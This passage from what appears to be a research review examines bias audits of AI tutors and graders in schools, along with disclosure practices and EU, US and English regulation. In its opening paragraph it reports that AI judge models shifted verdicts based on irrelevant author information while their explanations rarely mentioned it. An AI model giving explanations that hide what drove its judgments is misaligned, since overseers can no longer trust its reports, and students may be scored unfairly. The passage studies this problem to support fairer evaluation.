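A judge's bias about people is more serious. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) describes a test in which judges received irrelevant information about a text, such as its author's age or education. On average across all kinds of information, verdicts shifted by 18% for one set of texts and 23% for a set of creative writing. The largest shift, 74%, occurred when a Qwen model was told that an author was educated. Gender had little effect. The judges' explanations of their verdicts rarely mentioned such information, so reading them would not reveal the bias.

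In EduFair-Bench, the label was in the tutor's instructions, and the judge received only the conversation and a rubric. The judge could react to the label only if the tutor or student mentioned it. A dialect test lacks this protection because the judge has to read the dialect. If the judge treated "they be similar" as a mistake, it might mark down a tutor for not correcting it.

Even an unbiased judge can distort the measured gap between two groups. If it misses 10% of the replies that give away an answer and wrongly flags 10% of the others in both groups, a true gap of 10 percentage points appears as 8. A judge that wrongly flags 15% of replies to one group and 10% of replies to the other produces a 5-point gap even when no tutor has given away an answer.

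Auditors need to compare a judge model with human raters separately for each group. The human check in EduFair-Bench covered 18 conversations, an average of two for each of the nine labels, which is far too few for this comparison. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* estimates one judge's favoritism from the verdicts of other judges, without human ratings. This is cheaper but can't detect a bias that all the judges share.

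### Stated labels, names and no label at all

Many audits tell the model a student's race or gender outright, which a school product might never do. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) tested how much the findings depend on the way this information is signaled. They asked seven models for advice and other help across eight tasks, and signaled the user's age, gender or race in six ways. Each way produced 24 comparisons, one for each attribute on each task.

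When users stated their group, 20 of the 24 comparisons showed statistically significant differences. When a name appeared in a product's instructions to the model, only one did. Nine did when the cue was earlier conversations written by real people, which Weeber and colleagues consider the most realistic cue. These counts don't measure the size of the differences, and with more than ten million responses, even small differences can be significant. But only two of those nine comparisons showed the same differences between groups with another cue. An audit that relies on stated labels can therefore find the wrong differences, as well as too many.

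*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) measured how cues to a user's demographic group changed models' answers to questions about health, pay and the law, and found that the type of cue mattered more than the group. The changes for Black and White users correlated at 0.98 when the type of cue was the same, but the changes for users of the same race correlated at only 0.66 when the types differed. Names and earlier conversations produced almost no racial gap, but stated labels and dialect often produced one. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some cues favored Black users and others favored White users.

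If a school's product passes only a student's first name to the model, the risk of bias may therefore be smaller than audits of stated labels suggest. A school can't assume this if the product also passes on students' own writing, which may contain dialect. In EduFair-Bench, names were a weaker cue than stated labels for GPT-5 mini, but not for Llama 3.1 8B in physics. The safest approach is to record what a product sends to its model and build the audit from those cues.

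### Audits of models that developers have replaced

Most published audits of bias in education tested models that their developers have since replaced with newer ones. Alghamdi and Alghizzi report that several studies in their review used versions that developers have updated or withdrawn. Another 27% of the studies named no version, so nobody can tell exactly which model they tested. Reviews add to the delay. Theirs appeared in September 2026 and covers nothing published after December 2025.

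Older results still suggest which faults to look for, and they apply directly to any product that still runs an old model. They are a poor guide to the size, or even the direction, of a bias in a new model. In the study by Weeber and colleagues, results agreed less across models (correlations of 0.68 to 0.88) than across cues (0.91 to 0.96).

Researchers can reduce the problem by publishing audits that others can repeat on each new model. Zhao and colleagues released their questions, prompts and rubrics for this purpose. Repeating their audit takes substantial computing. Testing GPT-5 mini on 30% of the questions took 126,175 requests and about 101 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), and at that rate the full set would take almost 340 million tokens. A vendor could run a smaller version after every change of model and save the full audit for major updates.

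### Students missing from the tests

None of the 52 second-language studies compared speakers of different dialects, examined heritage speakers, who grew up with a language at home, or tested the effect of a first language written in the opposite direction to the second. Most covered university students writing in English as a foreign language, so they provide little evidence about schoolchildren or spoken answers.

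Much of the other evidence, including the essays in PERSUADE and the math answers from ASSISTments, comes from American students. Results for labels such as "Hispanic" may not help a school in a country where caste, region or religion matters more. Gupta and colleagues did test Indian profiles, but the students they described were invented.

Broad labels also leave people out. EduFair-Bench has only "female" and "male" for gender, and its "immigrant" label covers both refugees and children whose parents moved for work. Omitting nonbinary students could matter, because Weeber and colleagues found strong differences between nonbinary users and male or female users on six of eight tasks, especially when users stated their gender.

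Few audits combine several attributes. The four attributes in EduFair-Bench form 24 combinations, so a simulation covering all of them would need less than three times as many conversations as one testing the nine labels separately. In real data, groups shrink quickly when attributes are combined. If half of 1,000 students are girls, 10% are English language learners and 15% have a disability, and these attributes are unrelated, only seven or eight students are girls who are English language learners and have a disability.

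### Better tests or action now

Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, argue that poor evaluation is the main reason generative models remain unfair. Researchers use different prompts, groups and measures, so they can't tell whether a fix reduced a bias, moved it elsewhere or only changed the test result.

Researchers had one model, Qwen2.5 7B, write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four kinds of text. For the worst-affected group, stereotyped words appeared in 23% of story continuations but only 4% of personnel memos. An auditor who flagged anything above 5% would fail the model on stories and pass it on memos.

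The example is weaker than it seems because stories and memos are different tasks, and a model can be acceptable for one and not the other. The 5% rule also measures how often stereotypes appear rather than how much the four groups differ, and the groups' average results across all the texts were nearly the same. This is a reason for schools to test a product on the task it will perform.

Still, research in education supports much of the argument. The essays that Badola and colleagues generated appeared to reduce bias but mainly corrected general leniency. Weissburg and colleagues left Llama's many refusals out of their bias scores. Vladimirova and colleagues propose a standard "Fairness Card" on which researchers and developers would report such choices, including how they count refusals. They acknowledge that people could still pick prompts that make a model look good.

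*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) concludes from 28 cases in education, medicine and other fields that evaluators should measure how AI changes what people can do over time, separately for each kind of user. One way it defines this change is ability after using the AI minus ability before. In a school, that would credit the AI with everything students learned in the meantime, so studies need a comparison group. They also take months, and the vendor may replace the model before they end, so evaluators still need quick audits of each new version.

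Vladimirova and colleagues discuss the opposing view that unfairness comes mainly from training data and from how companies build and deploy their systems, so improving those should come first. They reply that nobody can know whether such improvements work without reliable tests. That is a good reason to test every fix, but not to delay all fixes until reliable tests exist.

Some fixes are easy and unlikely to hurt anyone. A vendor can leave a student's race out of a request for feedback on a paragraph without knowing exactly how much including it changes the comments. Google turned off its shortcut for behavior plans without having replicated the reported bias. A model that gives full marks to a worksheet with two wrong answers out of six is unfit to grade it, regardless of what an audit finds about differences between student groups.

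Other fixes can do harm if they target the wrong cause. If coarse score bands caused the gap between German and Japanese speakers in Gayed's study, adding points for Japanese speakers would make the scores unfair. A school should wait for better evidence before adjusting scores this way, and in the meantime have a person grade any essay that affects a student's future.

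## What developers disclose and what the law requires

Suppose a school notices in March that its essay grader gives English language learners lower scores than it did in February. The vendor may have switched to a new foundation model or edited the instructions, or the March assignment may have been harder for these students. To find out, an evaluator can have the product grade the February essays again. If those essays now score lower, the product has changed. If the evaluator then restores the old instructions but keeps the new model, and the scores recover, the new instructions are probably the cause. The evaluator can do this only if the vendor has kept a record of its model versions and instructions and will share it.

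Evaluators also ask what data a model was trained and tested on. A school with many Vietnamese speakers can't rely on a vendor's claim that its essay grader is fair unless the test essays included some by Vietnamese speakers. If the grader was trained on human-scored essays, the school also needs to know who wrote and scored them.

### Research before ChatGPT

Yan, Sha and colleagues (2023), in *Practical and Ethical Challenges of Large Language Models in Education*, reviewed 118 studies published from 2017 to 2022. Researchers had released both code and data for only 11 of them, code alone for 12, data alone for 20, and neither for 75. Nobody else could replicate the 107 studies with missing code or data without the original researchers' help.

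The reviewers also rated each study on a transparency index that Chaudhry, Cukurova and Luckin developed for educational products (*A Transparency Index Framework for AI in Education*, 2022). The index has three tiers, and each includes everything in the tiers before it.

| Tier | Transparent to | What the developer has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI researchers and practitioners | The model, its training settings and trained parameters, the software, and how the data were processed |
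| 2 | Educational technology experts | Accuracy figures, the mix of gender, race and religion in the data, outside tools, and the main factors behind each prediction |
| 3 | Teachers and parents | Tests with users, explanations in plain sentences, known weaknesses, and training for the person who makes the final decision |

Of the 118 studies, 109 reached Tier 1 at most and the other nine reached Tier 2 at most. None reached Tier 3.

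The result for teachers and parents partly reflects how early the systems were in their development. Researchers had tried only seven of them in real learning environments, and laboratory prototypes have no teachers to train. The index is also very demanding. Its tiers build on each other, so a product can't count as transparent to parents until its developer has published the trained parameters, which few parents could use. Tier 3 even includes the carbon footprint of training.

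Under a strict reading of the index, a product built on a closed foundation model such as GPT can't reach Tier 1, even if the vendor publishes everything it knows, because the model's developer keeps the parameters secret. This problem was rarer in the studies that Yan and colleagues reviewed, since 109 of them used BERT or one of its variants, older models that anyone can download. Outsiders then mainly lacked the researchers' code and data, but today they may also lack the model, because the developer of a closed model can withdraw it.

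### What vendors and model developers publish now

Recent disclosures about school products vary widely. Google and Eedi published the full instructions for their mathematics tutor, while Carnegie Learning's account of its LiveHint AI audit gave no figures.

Foundation-model developers averaged 40 points out of 100 on a Stanford-led team's Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2025, down from 58 in 2024. The criteria and the set of companies changed between the two editions, so the drop exaggerates any change in behavior.

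A vendor can publish its own instructions to the model, the data it attaches and its test results, even when the model's developer keeps the training data secret. It can also compare scores between groups, which requires only the finished product.

### A disclosure for an essay grader

An imaginary vendor might publish the following about a grader for middle school essays.

| Item | Entry | Who can use it |
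|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact name and version, in use since September 1 | Researchers who want to repeat a test |
| Instructions and rubric | Full text, with the date of each change | Teachers checking what the grader rewards; evaluators tracing a fault |
| Data sent to the model | Essay, rubric and grade level, but no name or ELL status | Parents; auditors choosing which cues to test |
| Sample essays | 12 essays with scores, three of them by ELLs | Evaluators looking for a source of bias |
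| Test essays | 2,000 essays from four states, each with two human scores; QWK between raters 0.74 | District staff comparing the test with their own students |
| Overall results | QWK 0.76, SMD −0.01 | District staff comparing products |
| Results for ELLs | 400 essays, SMD −0.08 (95% interval −0.13 to −0.03) | District staff and researchers |
| Results for other students | 1,600 essays, SMD +0.01 (95% interval −0.02 to +0.04) | District staff and researchers |
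| Repeated grading | 6% of essays get a different score the second time | Teachers handling complaints |
| Not tested | Dialect, students with disabilities, essays over 1,000 words | Teachers deciding which essays to grade themselves |
| Student data | Deleted after 30 days and never used for training | Parents and privacy officers |
| Known faults | Date, cause, students affected and correction | Schools that need to regrade work |

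The group results are more informative than a statement that the grader "passed a bias test". The estimated gap for ELLs, −0.08, is inside the usual limit of 0.10, but its interval extends to −0.13, so the vendor has not shown that the true gap is inside the limit. To show that, the vendor would need six or seven times as many ELL essays, assuming the estimate stayed the same. A district with few ELLs might accept this uncertainty, and one with many could ask for a larger test.

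The list of untested cases takes little work to write and is probably the most useful item for a teacher, because it shows when to grade an essay by hand. Chaudhry and colleagues similarly argue that drivers who use an autopilot need to know when not to trust it, such as in heavy rain, but not how it recognizes road signs.

### Objections to disclosure

Vendors may reasonably withhold code and, in some cases, instructions that took months to refine, to keep competitors from copying their work. But error rates for ELLs reveal almost nothing about how a grader works, so this concern is a weak reason not to publish them. A vendor could also show its instructions to an independent auditor under a confidentiality agreement. Some outside check is necessary anyway because, as Chaudhry and colleagues note, users cannot easily find out whether a company has hidden something.

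Publishing detailed results can reveal individual students' scores. If a school publishes the average score of its only two Somali speakers, each of them can work out the other's score. Vendors can avoid this by pooling schools and leaving out very small groups, but then readers can't see results for the smallest groups. Giving approved researchers restricted access to the full results would be better for those groups.

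If an evaluator publishes its test essays, a vendor can more easily tune its grader to those essays without making it fairer in general. PERSUADE is a public collection, so its essays may already be in a foundation model's training data, even if the vendor never tried to game the test. An evaluator can instead publish the method and a few examples, keep most of the test essays secret, and replace them from time to time.

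The hardest objection to answer is that nobody will read the disclosure documents. Chaudhry and colleagues interviewed nine educators, five school technology experts and four AI practitioners in the United Kingdom. Ethical AI was a new topic for 17 of the 18. The practitioners put little effort into transparency because schools did not ask for it. One educator called the tier of documentation meant for teachers and parents "too esoteric". The interviews took place before ChatGPT, so awareness has probably grown, but teachers still have little time to read technical documents.

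Chaudhry and colleagues reply that documentation helps even when users ignore it, because developers who have to write down an assumption are more likely to check it. This is plausible, but their interviews didn't test it. A stronger reply is that one competent reader can protect many schools, since a state agency or a group of districts could read the full documentation and give teachers a one-page summary.

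### Consent and student data

Students' writing is valuable for training automated graders, but researchers have often said little about how they obtained it. Among the studies that trained models further on students' text, Yan and colleagues found none that explained how students had consented or how the researchers had protected the data. The researchers may have had consent without mentioning it, but Yan and colleagues note that platforms often include consent in the sign-up process, where students may not realize that a forum post could become training data. Such posts can contain phone numbers and addresses, which a trained model might reproduce.

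A student who has to use an AI grader for class can't freely refuse to let it process an essay. Consent means more for optional uses, so a school could ask the student separately whether the vendor may keep the essay, train a model on it or share it with researchers. Refusing should not affect the student's access to the product.

Testing for bias requires some of the most sensitive data about students, such as their race and disabilities. A vendor could build a test set from students who agree to provide both essays and demographic data, and leave that data out of its everyday product. Volunteers may write differently from other students, though, so the vendor should check that human raters give their essays scores similar to those in the schools it serves.

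### Auditing by teachers in Hawai'i

Group statistics can't show that a lesson gets a community's history wrong for everyone. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four one-hour workshops with 22 public elementary school teachers on the island of O'ahu, where the curriculum must include Hawaiian language and culture. Half the teachers said they had come across bias when using AI for education. One asked ChatGPT to organize traditional Hawaiian stories for the school year and found that it had mixed up two stories about Maui, a figure in Hawaiian legend.

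The researchers also showed the teachers AI-generated material, including a math problem about picking pineapples near Honolulu. Many found the problem offensive because pineapple plantations played a role in the colonization of Hawai'i, but some saw no bias. One group of teachers had never heard of a traditional bamboo stamp, so they did not recognize that an AI-generated image misrepresented it. An audit's results can therefore depend heavily on which teachers take part.

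The teachers proposed three kinds of tool:

- A source tracer would show who wrote a source and who had taught that person. Many Hawaiian stories and proverbs have several legitimate interpretations, so a teacher may trust a source because of its lineage.
- A perspective display would show whose views an answer includes and whose it omits.
- A flagging tool would let teachers and students report a problem and describe it.

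Zhao, Cha and colleagues combined these ideas into a design in which teachers add their reports to a shared database and experienced community members review uncertain cases. The researchers want the community to control the database, so that companies can't take cultural material to train models without giving anything back. The teachers disagreed about who should run it. One workshop preferred state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third was interested in letting each school decide.

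The design is still untested, and the teachers were volunteers from two schools. Reports alone would not show how common a fault is. Thirty reports about 50 lesson plans would be alarming, but thirty about 10,000 might not be. The database would be more useful if it also recorded how many outputs teachers had checked. With the community's permission, researchers could turn common complaints into test cases and run them on every new model. Someone would also have to pay the teachers for their time, since they already complained of having to double-check everything AI produced.

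### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act is the most detailed law on these questions, but its main rules for education do not apply yet. The Act treats four uses in education as *high-risk*: deciding admissions or assigning students to schools, evaluating what students have learned, assessing the level of education they should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. High-risk systems are legal if they meet requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight.

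The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) distinguish grades that count from feedback meant only to help students improve. The examples below come from these guidelines and from the Commission's web page for companies and schools, *Education and vocational training*.

| Use of AI | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Grading tests or assignments that count toward a final grade | Yes |
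| Writing progress reports that a teacher uses to decide grades | Yes |
| Recommending a beginner or advanced class to the school | Yes |
| Tutoring and feedback that do not affect grades | No |
| Practice that students choose to do, with no recognized certificate | No |
| Suggesting courses to students based on interests they enter themselves | No |

An automated grader remains high-risk even if a teacher reviews its grades. The draft exempts some narrow tasks, such as averaging marks students already have, unless the system profiles individuals.

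Much of the unequal treatment that researchers have found would fall outside the high-risk rules. A tutor that gives English language learners fewer demanding questions is not high-risk if its output is not used to determine their grades. The Commission reasons that such tools support learning and generally don't make final decisions about students. But a year of weaker tutoring can also lower a student's grades, and the school may never notice the connection.

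General chatbots create another gap, because the classification depends on the provider's intended purpose. A chatbot that its provider does not offer for grading is not high-risk just because a teacher pastes essays into it. Under Article 25 of the Act, however, a school that adopts such a chatbot for official grading can take on the provider's legal duties.

The high-risk rules for education will apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because technical standards were late. Only one standard, on quality management, had come out by October 2026. Following the standards is voluntary, but a company that does so is legally presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that infers emotions in educational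 institutions, except for medical or safety reasons.

The EU AI Act comes close to requiring providers to test for differences between groups. Annex IV requires technical documentation to include "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups" on which the provider intends the system to be used (European Commission). A provider can hardly report those figures without measuring them. Article 10 also requires providers to record where their data came from and examine it for biases that could lead to discrimination (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya).

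These provisions set no maximum gap like the 0.10 limit and do not specify which groups to compare. A provider could report accuracy by age but not by first language unless regulators or standards require more. Providers give the technical documentation to authorities on request, not to the public, so parents may never see it.

Providers need sensitive data to test for bias. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the 2026 amendments extended the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias in certain cases. The Act allows providers to use sensitive data only when it is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough. Providers must protect the sensitive data and delete it after correcting the bias.

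### Rules in the United States and England

American and English schools must comply with discrimination and privacy laws, but the main rules do not prescribe a test of how a grading model treats different groups.

| Rule | Force | What it covers | Prescribed group test |
|---|---|---|---|
| US civil rights laws (Title VI, Title IX, Section 504) | Binding on schools with federal funds | Discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex or disability | None |
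| US Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act | Binding on schools with federal funds | Disclosure of student records | None |
| US Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule | Binding on online services | Parental consent for data from children under 13 | None |
| California's student privacy law, as an example of state law | Binding on vendors | Sale of student data and targeted advertising | None |
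| England's Equality Act duty | Binding on state schools | Regard for equality when making decisions | None, but schools may have to investigate |
| Department for Education product safety standards, England | Guidance | Filtering, monitoring, privacy and testing of generative AI | No comparison of scores between groups |

The English equality duty may require more than its wording suggests. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached it by failing to take reasonable steps to check whether facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court held that the duty still applied even though the supplier had kept its training data confidential. A school that buys grading software without asking about bias could face a similar argument.

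In England, the qualifications regulator Ofqual stated in 2024 that exam boards may not use AI as the sole marker of students' work. A person must therefore be involved, but that person may not notice bias. Ofqual's rules do not cover everyday classwork.

### Certificates and contracts

Voluntary certification could save schools from checking every product themselves, but its value depends on what the certifier tests. *Explainability and Certification of AI-Generated Educational Assessments* (Yaacoub, Assaghir and Kar, 2026) proposes a certificate for AI-written test questions. Each question would carry a record of its origin, the thinking skill it is meant to test, any changes by reviewers and possible ethical problems. Software would approve some questions and reject others or send them to a person.

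Yaacoub and colleagues tried the idea on 500 computer science questions. The record would help a university trace a bad question to the model and instructions that produced it. It would not be enough to certify a grader, because that requires evidence from students' work. Automatic approval is also risky because part of the evidence is the model's own explanation of the question, which can be fluent but wrong.

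A school district can make a recommendation binding by writing it into a vendor's contract, without a new law. The contract could require the vendor to report results by group before each model change takes effect, keep student work out of training data and allow independent audits. It could also require the vendor to regrade, at its own expense, any work affected by a fault.

A single school has little power to negotiate such terms and may have too few students in each group to check the results. Districts that buy together would have more bargaining power and more students in each group. They could also agree on one set of questions for vendors, which would spare small vendors from filling in a different form for every school.
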